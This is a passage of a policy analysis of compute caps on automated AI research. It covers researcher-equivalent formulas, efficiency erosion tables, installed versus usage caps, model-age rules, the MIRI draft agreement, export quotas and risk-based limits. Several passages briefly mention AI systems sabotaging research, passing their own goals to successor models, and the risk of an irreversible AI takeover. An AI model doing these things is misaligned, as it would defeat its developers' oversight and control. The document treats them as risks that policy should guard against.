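A simple formula converts a compute budget into a number of AI researchers:

*AI researchers = chips × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day*

A researcher-day is the work one person does in a day, and the last term is the number of tokens an AI system needs to do the same work. Suppose a rule lets a developer run AI researchers on 10,000 chips, 1 percent of its fleet of a million. Each chip runs many copies of the model at once, which together produce 500 tokens per second, or about 43 million a day. All 10,000 chips produce 432 billion tokens a day. If the system needs 20 million tokens for a researcher-day, the limit allows the equivalent of 21,600 human researchers, more than five times the staff of the imaginary NormalCorp.

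These inputs are illustrative, and the tokens per researcher-day are the hardest to estimate. If difficult research takes 2 billion tokens per researcher-day, the same chips replace only 216 people. The same limit could therefore be very loose or quite strict depending on that number, and a regulator would have to measure it again for every new model.

The choice of model matters about as much. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run. With today's most capable models, agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run, the same chips would supply as many hours as 8 billion employees. A developer under a limit could therefore choose between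 a few strong AI researchers and many more weaker ones.

The number of AI researchers overstates how much they would achieve. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that when two teams make the same discovery, the second copy is mostly worthless. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will raise AI capabilities dramatically. Duplication also makes a limit on compute less effective, because the researchers removed were partly repeating each other's work. Under the harsh penalty mentioned earlier, where 50 times as many researchers make research five times as fast, removing 90 percent of the AI researchers would cut their useful output by only about 60 percent.

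### How a fixed limit erodes

AI of a given ability gets cheaper very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

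If the number of researchers per chip also grew 13-fold a year, the 21,600 in the example would become 280,000 after one year. But the price of a given level of performance can fall faster than the FLOP needed to reach it. Cheaper hardware explains part of the drop in price, but only about 1.5-fold a year, judging by Roodman and Bye's comparison with the price of computation. Shrinking profit margins probably explain more. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, whereas technical progress can continue. A developer running its own models on its own chips gains nothing from a smaller markup.

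Researchers remove the effect of markups by looking at open models, which tend to sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can host them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices overall fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Tadepalli uses the same study's data on open models to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond falls only about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate comes from a small set of models over a year and a half, so he combines it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

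Here is what those rates would do to the limit of 10,000 chips:

| Efficiency gain per year | Researchers after one year | After two years | Chips for the original 21,600 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 32,000 | 49,000 | 4,400 |
| 2.5-fold | 54,000 | 135,000 | 1,600 |
| 3.2-fold | 69,000 | 221,000 | 980 |
| 7.5-fold | 162,000 | 1.2 million | 180 |

At the middle rates, a regulator would have to cut the limit by 60 to 70 percent every year to keep the number of AI researchers constant. The rate could be lower for research than for benchmarks. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the cost of finished, open-ended work falls more slowly because it includes retries, checks and a person's approval.

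Better hardware would also weaken a limit on FLOP/s. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a developer could run more AI researchers under the same limit by replacing its old chips with ones that have faster memory. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips performed no better than before, the chips added that year could run about 2.25 times as many agents per FLOP/s as the older ones.

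Some of the efficiency gains come from the research that a limit is meant to slow, so a tight limit should weaken more slowly than past trends suggest. It would still weaken, because people would keep working on efficiency. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, describes this weakening as one of the biggest pitfalls even of a complete pause in training.

### Efficiency gains and capability gains

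Cheaper AI researchers are only half of the feedback loop in Tadepalli's October 2026 model. Efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. The chips and the human staff stay fixed, and each sets a ceiling on research output *R*:

*R ≤ H + X*

*R ≤ H ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))*

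*H* is the number of human researchers, *X* is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, and *α* is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is 0.61 in the central case. The first ceiling comes from the total supply of labour, and the second from the tasks only people can do. A limit on internal research inference reduces *X* but does not change *α*.

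Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers. Tadepalli's full formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the people would produce alone:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 2,000 people | Worth 20,000 people | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.7 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 90 percent | 3.0 | 20 | 367 |

When AI can do half the tasks, cutting AI labour from 20,000 to 2,000 reduces research output by a bit less than half, because people are already the main bottleneck. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the same cut reduces output by 85 percent. An inference limit therefore has more effect as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic put the share of work led by Claude in August 2026 at 26 percent. If that is roughly the share of tasks AI can do, even unlimited AI labour would only have multiplied the company's research output by about 2.2, so a limit then could not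 have slowed research much.

This could change soon. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model succeeds at 50 percent of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and in his model each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. At that pace, software progress alone would take AI from doing half of research tasks to doing 90 percent in about 17 months. However, the estimate assumes that a task is hard for AI only if it takes people a long time. If choosing a good research direction is quick for people but hard for AI, the remaining tasks could take much longer to automate.

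Tadepalli recommends that policymakers who want to slow AI target efficiency. His reason is that whether an explosion happens depends on the slower kind of progress, which is efficiency in 80 percent of his simulations. At his central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent would rule out an explosion.

In the model, a fixed limit on chips would only delay an explosion, because the conditions for one don't depend on the amount of compute. If a limit took away 90 percent of the chips running AI researchers, efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year would make up for the loss in about two and a half years, or somewhat longer if the limit also slowed those gains.

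In the model, a limit that shrinks as efficiency improves could prevent an explosion. With each doubling of efficiency, the limit would have to fall by about 4 percent at the central estimate and by about a third at the top of Tadepalli's 95 percent range. The cuts would need to follow measured efficiency, because a schedule fixed in advance would fall behind if progress accelerated. But estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

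The 4 percent figure is therefore a poor basis for a rule. The model leaves out experiment compute, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as just an efficient worker.

### Shifting chips between researchers and experiments

Under one combined limit, a developer would divide its chips between researchers and experiments to make the most progress. Suppose it starts with an even split, and research follows the production formula from the discussion of experiment compute, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. If each chip then supports ten times as many researchers, the best split gives researchers 24 percent of the chips and experiments 76 percent. Research becomes 2.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if the developer keeps the even split. A combined limit therefore also weakens as each chip supports more researchers, but research speeds up by less than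 the number of researchers grows, because experiments become the bottleneck.

A limit only on the compute that runs AI researchers has no effect unless it is lower than what the developer would use anyway. Anthropic's AI-driven work took 12 percent of R&D compute in that one week of July 2026, so a 15 percent limit would have had no effect. A tighter limit would free chips that the developer could use for experiments. In the same formula, again starting from an even split, halving the chips that run AI researchers slows research by 25 percent if the freed chips go to experiments and by 33 percent if they can't be used for research.

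In the *Athanor* project, the agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments. Fewer agents could probably have kept the same chips busy, so a limit on agents would have done little, while a limit on experiments would have slowed the project almost immediately. For research that needs a lot of thought and few chips, such as the memory-saving method ZeRO, a limit on agents would slow the work and a limit on experiments would do little. If only experiments were limited, a developer could also run more agents to design each experiment more carefully. Limiting just one of the two works best when the other can't easily replace it, and how easily it can is the same unresolved question about the elasticity of substitution.

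### Limiting which models may do research

A government could restrict which models do the research instead of counting chips. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The most extreme version would ban all use of AI in AI research. Another version, which the group considers more complicated, would set a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

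A nine-month rule would reduce the capability of the AI doing the research, which a chip limit does not change. In Tadepalli's model, if the newest system could do 90 percent of research tasks, one from nine months earlier could do only about a third, assuming time horizons kept growing at their recent pace. With AI labour worth 20,000 people, the company in the table would then produce 2.6 times as much as its human staff would alone, instead of 20 times as much. Cutting AI labour tenfold would reduce output by slightly less.

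Anthropic's own figures also suggest that the rule would be strict. In August 2026, it would have restricted the company to models that finished training by November 2025. As late as February 2026, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development. Those older models might lead more than that now, because staff may have needed time to learn what they could do.

The AI Futures Project claims several advantages for the rule. It would delay when AI systems become capable of sabotaging research or training their successors to share their goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for internal research, which would give society more time to respond. A new model could not contribute to research until nine months after its training, so AI researchers could not go through several generations in a few weeks. The rule would have the largest effect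 if progress were very fast, because models would then improve much more in nine months. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

In the group's modelling, the model-age rule leads to faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones than share minimums do. Share minimums reserve part of a developer's compute for customers or safety research. The group thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and AI systems can help more with safety, which counts in favour of the model-age rule. But the group says it has not examined the rule as closely as its main recommendations, and it would ultimately prefer limits based on outside assessments of each company's risk.

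A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post raises two objections. Capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. It would also be hard to say when training ends, because developers keep adjusting models after release. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, companies would have a reason not to fix safety problems in the models doing their research. If adjustments did not count, a company could keep improving an old model with new methods, or train it on a newer model's output.

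Auditors would also have to determine from what a model is doing whether it is conducting or assisting AI research. An agent that designs a new training method clearly is. It is less clear whether the rule should cover a new model that fixes a bug in software used by both researchers and customers, summarises a published paper or writes practice problems for the next model. These cases would come up constantly, because Claude already takes part in most of Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic has sorted that work into 378 categories. The list might give auditors a starting point, but Anthropic has not published it.

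Testing is especially hard to restrict, because the obvious way to find out whether a new model can do AI research is to give it AI research to do. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. It suggests setting aside a fixed share of compute for safety research, with published results, and banning AI systems from doing safety research on the rest, so auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety. The group thinks auditors could learn to classify the remaining work with some practice, though they would need to see what the models were doing inside the company.

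## Should a cap apply to chips held or chips used?

A government could avoid deciding what counts as AI research by using an installed-compute cap, which limits the AI chips a developer may own or rent, usually measured by their combined top speed. The developer would report its chips, and chip sellers and cloud companies could confirm the numbers. Nobody would need to know what the chips were used for. A usage cap instead limits how much compute the developer may use for research over some period, such as a year. The developer would have to report what it used its chips for, and someone would have to check that it had labelled the work correctly.

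Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses half of them for research. It faces either an installed cap of 100 or a usage cap of 50 on research:

| What the developer does | Research | Customers | Installed cap of 100 | Usage cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 50 | 50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Turns all its customers away | 100 | 0 | Allowed | Banned |
| Adds chips for customers | 50 | 150 | Banned | Allowed |
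| Adds chips for both | 100 | 100 | Banned | Banned |

Under the installed cap, the developer can double its research compute by giving up its revenue. Few companies could afford that for long, but one that expected automated research to put it far ahead might try it for a few months. The possible increase varies a lot between companies. Based on estimated spending shares for 2025, OpenAI could have doubled its research compute and Anthropic could have raised its own by about two thirds. Z.ai, which already spent 95 percent of its compute budget on research and development, could have added only about 5 percent.

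A usage cap prevents this shift only if someone can tell research from other work. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a yearly cap on the compute each company uses for research. He says synthetic data and internal uses such as finance are hard to classify. His rule of thumb is to count any compute the company controls if the output benefits its research in some way, including compute it pays for through access to other companies' models. Read literally, this rule would count much of the compute used to serve customers, because developers can train new models on customers' conversations.

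He also suggests a rough estimate of research compute: the company's total minus the compute used for inference. In the example, 100 minus 50 leaves 50 for research. But if the company labels 20 units of AI researchers' work as customer service, the estimate is still 50 when the true figure is 70. He would therefore add a separate cap on single training runs, which are harder to mislabel. The estimate also requires knowing the company's total compute, so even a usage cap needs a reliable count of chips.

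### What each cap costs

An installed cap restricts useful applications along with research. felipecalerof makes this argument against moratoriums on new data centres, saying they would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. If customers in the example wanted twice as much compute, the developer would have to refuse half their requests or give up research entirely.

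It isn't obvious whether a developer under a cap on installed chips would cut back on research or on serving customers. A chip shortage would raise the prices customers pay, so a company that needed money might move chips from research to customers, while one that cared more about its next model might do the opposite. The cap could therefore reduce research by more or less than its designers intended, and they would have little control over the outcome.

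With a usage cap of 50, the developer could double its customer service by expanding to 150 units. But this cap would require more intrusive oversight, since auditors would have to look at work that companies consider secret. The extra chips would also remain available for research if the rule failed, a danger covered in a later section. A government could limit that danger by combining the two caps. With an installed cap of 150 and a usage cap of 50, customer service could still double, but a developer that broke the usage cap could at most triple its research compute.

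### Speed, running time and better chips

In his study of past innovations, Barnett gives examples of a hardware cap and a FLOP cap. The hardware cap is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, or five H100s, which a government could enforce with a central registry and chips that prove their location. The FLOP cap is 10^21 FLOP a month, which a government could enforce by allocating time on centralised cloud computers or by requiring chips that count their own operations.

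Five H100s at 40 percent utilisation would use up the monthly budget in about six days. Under the hardware cap, they could run all month and perform about five times as many operations as the budget allows. A developer under a hardware cap can also get more computation from the same chips by raising utilisation. An increase from 15 to 35 percent would give it 2.3 times as much.

Both of Barnett's examples involve far less compute than an AI lab uses. The developer with a million chips from the earlier example performs 10^21 FLOP in about three seconds. Barnett's FLOP cap also covers operations for any purpose, so a developer could still move compute from customers to research. To prevent that, the cap would have to apply to research alone.

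A usage cap could count chip-hours instead of FLOP. Chip-hours are easier to read off a bill, but a developer could do more research in the same number of hours by installing faster chips or keeping its chips busier. felipecalerof prefers to count FLOP across all research activities, including failed runs, because chip-hours and spending are easier to game.

A cap on the number of installed chips would loosen with every new generation of chips, so most designs limit processing speed instead. US export rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can perform twice as many operations under the same cap. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which matters for running automated AI researchers.

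### Whose chips count

A cap on chip ownership would miss the companies it was mainly meant for. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on chips owned by large cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An ownership cap would restrict these five, but OpenAI could still rent more chips.

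A cap on installed chips would have to count the chips each developer uses. No single cloud company can do this, because a developer may rent from several at once. Each company would have to report its counts to a central office that adds them up.

Even then, the developer in the example might be able to double its research without losing a customer, by licensing its model to a cloud company that would serve all the customers on the cloud company's own chips. Only 50 of the developer's units would then count toward the cap, so it could add another 50 for research. A cap that counted the chips a developer pays for would also treat similar companies differently. Anthropic pays for the compute in such arrangements and OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not, so Anthropic would have less room for research while offering customers much the same service.

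Google and Meta present a different problem, because they use their chips for much more than developing AI models. A cap on Google as a whole would restrict its search engine and cloud business, while a cap on Google DeepMind alone would need rules for chips that move between divisions. A regulator would also have to rely on the companies to report how they divide their chips between AI development and other uses.

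A company could also get around a cap by splitting itself up. If each company may use 50 units for research, two subsidiaries could use 100 between them and share the results. felipecalerof notes that a usage cap would have to count related companies together, and an installed cap would have to do the same. This can get complicated. SpaceX, for example, owns one AI developer and rents chips to another.

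### Limits on training and operating speed

Some proposals limit individual AI systems instead of companies. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would cap the computation behind any output of an AI model at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. It would also limit an AI system's speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first with quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

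The speed limit is about 100,000 H100s by Aguirre's conversion. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 17 times that, but the limit applies to each system, not to the whole company. The limit's effect on automated research would depend on whether thousands of agents that share their results count as one system.

The training limit depends even more on how people count compute. Aguirre includes every computation that could have changed the output, going back through the training data and any older models that helped produce it. The count stops where a person significantly changed the input. Discarded trial models do not count, so the limit, like the EU's guidelines, would miss most experiments in a lab where people choose the methods.

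If AI agents made those choices, it would be unclear where to stop counting. If the developer with a million chips used them all for a chain of experiments that AI systems ran and judged, the chain would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than six weeks. Aguirre's training limit would then work much like a cap on research compute, and it would become stricter as people did less of the research. But a company might avoid the limit by having an employee change something every few weeks, and auditors would have to decide whether the change was significant.

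Aguirre expects both limits to become harder to maintain. As chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and better algorithms might require lower limits. He would let an international agency adjust the limits.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes much stricter limits. The United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need inspectors' approval and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

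Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared facility if necessary. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task, so a developer could not avoid the rule by dividing its chips among racks in one building. A company could still have a million chips if inspectors could monitor how it used them. Otherwise, it would have to switch them off.

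The limit of 16 H100s is meant to constrain people who run a few chips for a long time. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with unregistered chips could therefore train a small model without approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

A fixed limit only works if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years to have the same effect, and it would eventually cover ordinary home computers. The agreement would therefore restrict research directly, including work on better training methods, more efficient chips and ways to train models across scattered sites. Barnett, who co-wrote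 the agreement, thought compute caps would need this kind of legal support.

The draft's closest equivalent to a cap on chips held is a power to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The council in charge could allow enough production to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The authors considered destroying existing chips but chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI, even though keeping them would make it easier for a country to break the agreement quickly. They acknowledge that their plan would still give up some of AI's benefits and the US lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

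The draft is weakest on AI systems that do research. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that existing models are not doing forbidden research. In August 2025, they thought this was manageable because AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement that started now would also have to monitor what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

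### Limits on national chip stocks

Governments have tried to limit the chips of whole countries, though to protect a lead over rivals rather than to slow AI research in general. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set limits for most countries that were neither close allies nor rivals such as China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limit as 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 for governments that signed an agreement with the United States. The rule itself set the limit in total processing performance (TPP), and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists a quota of 790 million TPP, or almost exactly 50,000 H100s.

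The rule also had to deal with rented chips and related companies. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, recognises that different companies might own a data centre, own its chips and use them. It says that the owner of the chips should apply for the special authorisation available to data centres. An exemption for allied countries did not cover companies whose parent had its headquarters outside those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. A separate exemption let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, which gave buyers a reason to set up more companies.

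Before the rule came out, ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) objected that a seller could not know whether a sale would take a country over its limit unless the government added up every company's sales. The government planned to publish a running total for each country. But Bean reports in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that the Trump administration rescinded the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025, so the system was never tested in practice.

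Most proposals for China set a ratio between its compute and America's. In a 2025 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, suggested keeping China's total compute at or below 10 percent of America's, counting both imports and Chinese production. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China and suggest aiming for a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1. A ratio doesn't limit the absolute growth of research compute, because China's limit would double if American compute doubled.

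It is also hard to know how many chips a country has. The Trump administration estimated that the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Even a limit on sales can be hard to convert into a number of chips. A US rule from January 2026 allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this meant up to 850,000 chips, but Phillips-Robins and Tan thought it could be as many as 2 million.

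Of these plans, a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company came closest to capping the chips that individual developers hold. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco* reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration was considering this limit, which would count Nvidia's H200 and a competing AMD chip together. An H200 has about the same top speed as an H100, so 75,000 of them would equal about 4 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But a limit on exports would not cover chips that Huawei makes or that a Chinese company rents abroad. Moolenaar's letter calls such remote access a loophole in US export controls.

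## How would limits on research use work?

Two plans from 2026 would limit how a developer uses its chips instead of how many it has. The AI Futures Project would reserve fixed shares of each developer's compute for customers and safety research. The blogger felipecalerof would cap the compute each developer uses for research in a year and tax research compute below the cap.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety

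The AI Futures Project suggests that each company use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else that improves its models, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. A company that uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for ordinary research would have to cut that to 5.

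The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate coding. It defines this milestone as the point when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all want to try moderate ones now, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

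A company could try to use the customers' share of compute for research. It might arrange for an outside firm to pay to use its model, generate millions of practice problems with graded answers, and sell them back. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data, and from training on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. These bans would hinder even honest companies, which could otherwise use customers' conversations to find and fix their models' failures.

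Percentages also allow research compute to grow with the company. By Epoch AI's estimates, the number of chips OpenAI used grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If that continued, 5 percent of its chips in 18 months would provide about as much compute as 50 percent do today. Research would still be slower than without the rule, but it might not be slower than it is now. The group suggests that auditors track the capabilities of internal models, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the government can raise the minimums if progress is too fast.

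The group believes that the US government could impose limits today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objects that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The president might try to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and courts might not let him use it to restrict data centres. The commenter expects a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. Without such an emergency, a law might well arrive after the milestone it was meant for.

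### A yearly cap with a tax below it

felipecalerof's plan sets a hard cap on the total FLOP a company may use for research in a year. Below the cap, the company pays a tax that rises with each additional FLOP, though small developers pay nothing. A separate cap on single training runs keeps a company from putting its whole yearly compute budget into one model. Limits on research slow progress only over the medium to long term, whereas one very large run could raise capabilities quickly.

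Suppose the developer with a million chips uses half of them for research, which comes to about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 30 percent utilisation. A cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year would cut this roughly tenfold. If no single run could exceed 10^26 FLOP, the company would need at least five runs to use its full allowance. A tax might exempt the first 10^26 FLOP, then apply at 50 percent to the next 2 × 10^26 and 100 percent to the rest. At $2 per chip-hour, the full allowance would cost about $930 million, and the tax would add about $560 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

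felipecalerof includes both a cap and a tax because he expects different kinds of harm. Loss of control over a model could come suddenly at some level of capability, so he wants a firm limit on how fast capabilities grow. Broader social disruption would probably increase gradually, and a tax could slow research while letting the most valuable projects continue. Setting the rate is difficult, however. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, so a company racing to automate research would probably pay an extra $560 million a year without much hesitation. The willingness to pay would also rise as AI researchers got better. Unless the tax rate were much higher, the cap would do nearly all the work.

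Under the plan, companies get a higher cap if they have an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that they can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then increase a company's research budget.

A single cap for all companies would restrict the largest ones most. Based on the chips each company had at the end of 2025, the 5 percent rule would leave OpenAI almost three times as much research compute as SpaceXAI. Under a common cap, both could use the same amount. felipecalerof acknowledges that this would help companies that are behind catch up, which makes some risks worse.

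### How much slower would research be?

The AI Futures Project tested its plan in its own forecasting model, using the median assumptions of two of its members. It assumed that the published safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In the projections, the limits greatly lengthen the period in which AI takes over research, but most of the extra time comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low.

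A hand calculation gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If compute is the only bottleneck, a tenfold cut makes research ten times slower. If research output varies with compute to the power 2/3, the slowdown is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6-fold. This second case uses the production formula from the section on experiment compute, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight on compute of two thirds. The slowdown is smaller if labour can easily replace compute. It is also smaller if safety research improves capabilities as much as the group assumes, because the cut is then only fivefold and the 4.6-fold slowdown falls to about 2.9-fold.

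As an example, the group imagines that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. If the company's stock of chips stayed the same, a 2.9-fold slowdown would stretch that to a little over four years, and a 4.6-fold slowdown to about seven.

### Where a cap has the most effect

The slowdown also depends on how much labour is available, and automation would supply a lot of it. This table shows how many times slower research becomes after a tenfold cut in compute, again with a weight of two thirds on compute. In the last two columns, AI has increased research labour 1,000-fold before the cut.

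| Elasticity of substitution | Cut to experiments, today's labour | Cut to experiments, 1,000 times the labour | Cut to both experiments and AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 3.1 | 1.04 | 10 |

On these estimates, a cap on experiments would slow research most in the case where a software intelligence explosion is least likely. At an elasticity of 0.71, the estimate from US manufacturing, the cap makes automated research almost ten times slower. But a shortage of experiments would probably have ended the feedback loop early even without a cap, so the cap would mostly delay ordinary progress. At 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's estimate from raw compute, an explosion is much more likely, but the cap slows research by less than 4 percent.

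The dilemma is weaker if the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, the range Tom Davidson of Forethought considers most likely. In that range, research could still speed up several-fold on a fixed stock of chips, and the cap would make it about 5 to 8 times slower.

A limit could also cover the chips that run AI researchers, as both plans do. Replacing experiments with AI labour then doesn't help a company much, because the labour needs the same chips. When AI does nearly all the work, a tenfold cut in chips reduces labour and experiments together, and the formula gives a tenfold slowdown at any elasticity. The real slowdown would be smaller if the AI researchers had been duplicating each other's work. It would also shrink over time, because each chip can run more AI researchers every year.

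Even a lasting tenfold slowdown would not necessarily stop the loop. In the version of Forethought's toy model that ends in an explosion, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, or after 80 months with a tenth of the chips.

### Gaining time too early

The AI Futures Project's main objection to constant shares, including its own, is that most of the extra time comes too early. In the toy model, a tenfold cut in compute adds 72 months, 58 percent of them during the first three doublings of efficiency. By the tenth doubling, when AI software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, the explosion is only four and a half months away, compared with two weeks without the cut.

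The group thinks extra time is worth most in those last months. felipecalerof describes a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which preparation does the most good. Researchers can study a dangerous ability best when models are close to having it. A six-month pause before the window opens only delays the window without lengthening it. He therefore prefers a slowdown that lasts through the whole window, although nobody can be sure when it begins or ends. A later section covers the catch-up that may follow a pause.

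One remedy is to make the limit stricter as AI improves. In the toy model, every doubling would take 20 months if the government cut research compute by a quarter after each one. A company that started with 5 percent of its compute for research would have about 1.2 percent left after five doublings. Each cut would be harder to impose, because the research it prevented would be worth more to the company and perhaps to the government. felipecalerof suggests automatic triggers that tighten the limits when a measurement crosses a threshold, or a schedule that applies unless someone overrides it. Either would make delays in tightening the limits less likely, but a government could still give in to pressure and suspend the rule.

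### Limiting the risk itself

The AI Futures Project would prefer that the government eventually limit each company's estimated risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a maximum.

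A company could meet such a limit by slowing down, by monitoring its agents more closely, or by using a less efficient type of model whose reasoning people can follow. If its models tried to pass their own goals on to their successors, it could withdraw them until it had a solution. Apart from slowing down, none of these measures would count towards meeting a cap on compute.

In the group's example of a very high-risk case, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies go at full speed and around 40 percent under the risk limits. With three leading companies, the group calculates an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, which is no longer than the transition would take at full speed. If the limits stretched the transition to 30 months, each company would have to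 stay just under 0.6 percent per month to keep the same total. The group calls 1 percent enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody has shown that assessors could tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from 0.5 percent, or even from 5 percent. METR already assesses risks at AI companies, but its risk report gives no numerical estimates. Companies would also pressure assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use a subjective verdict to punish a company it disliked. A limit on the percentage of compute applies equally to every company, and outsiders can more easily prove that a company broke it. The group therefore treats risk limits as something to build up to.

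### Limits on capability

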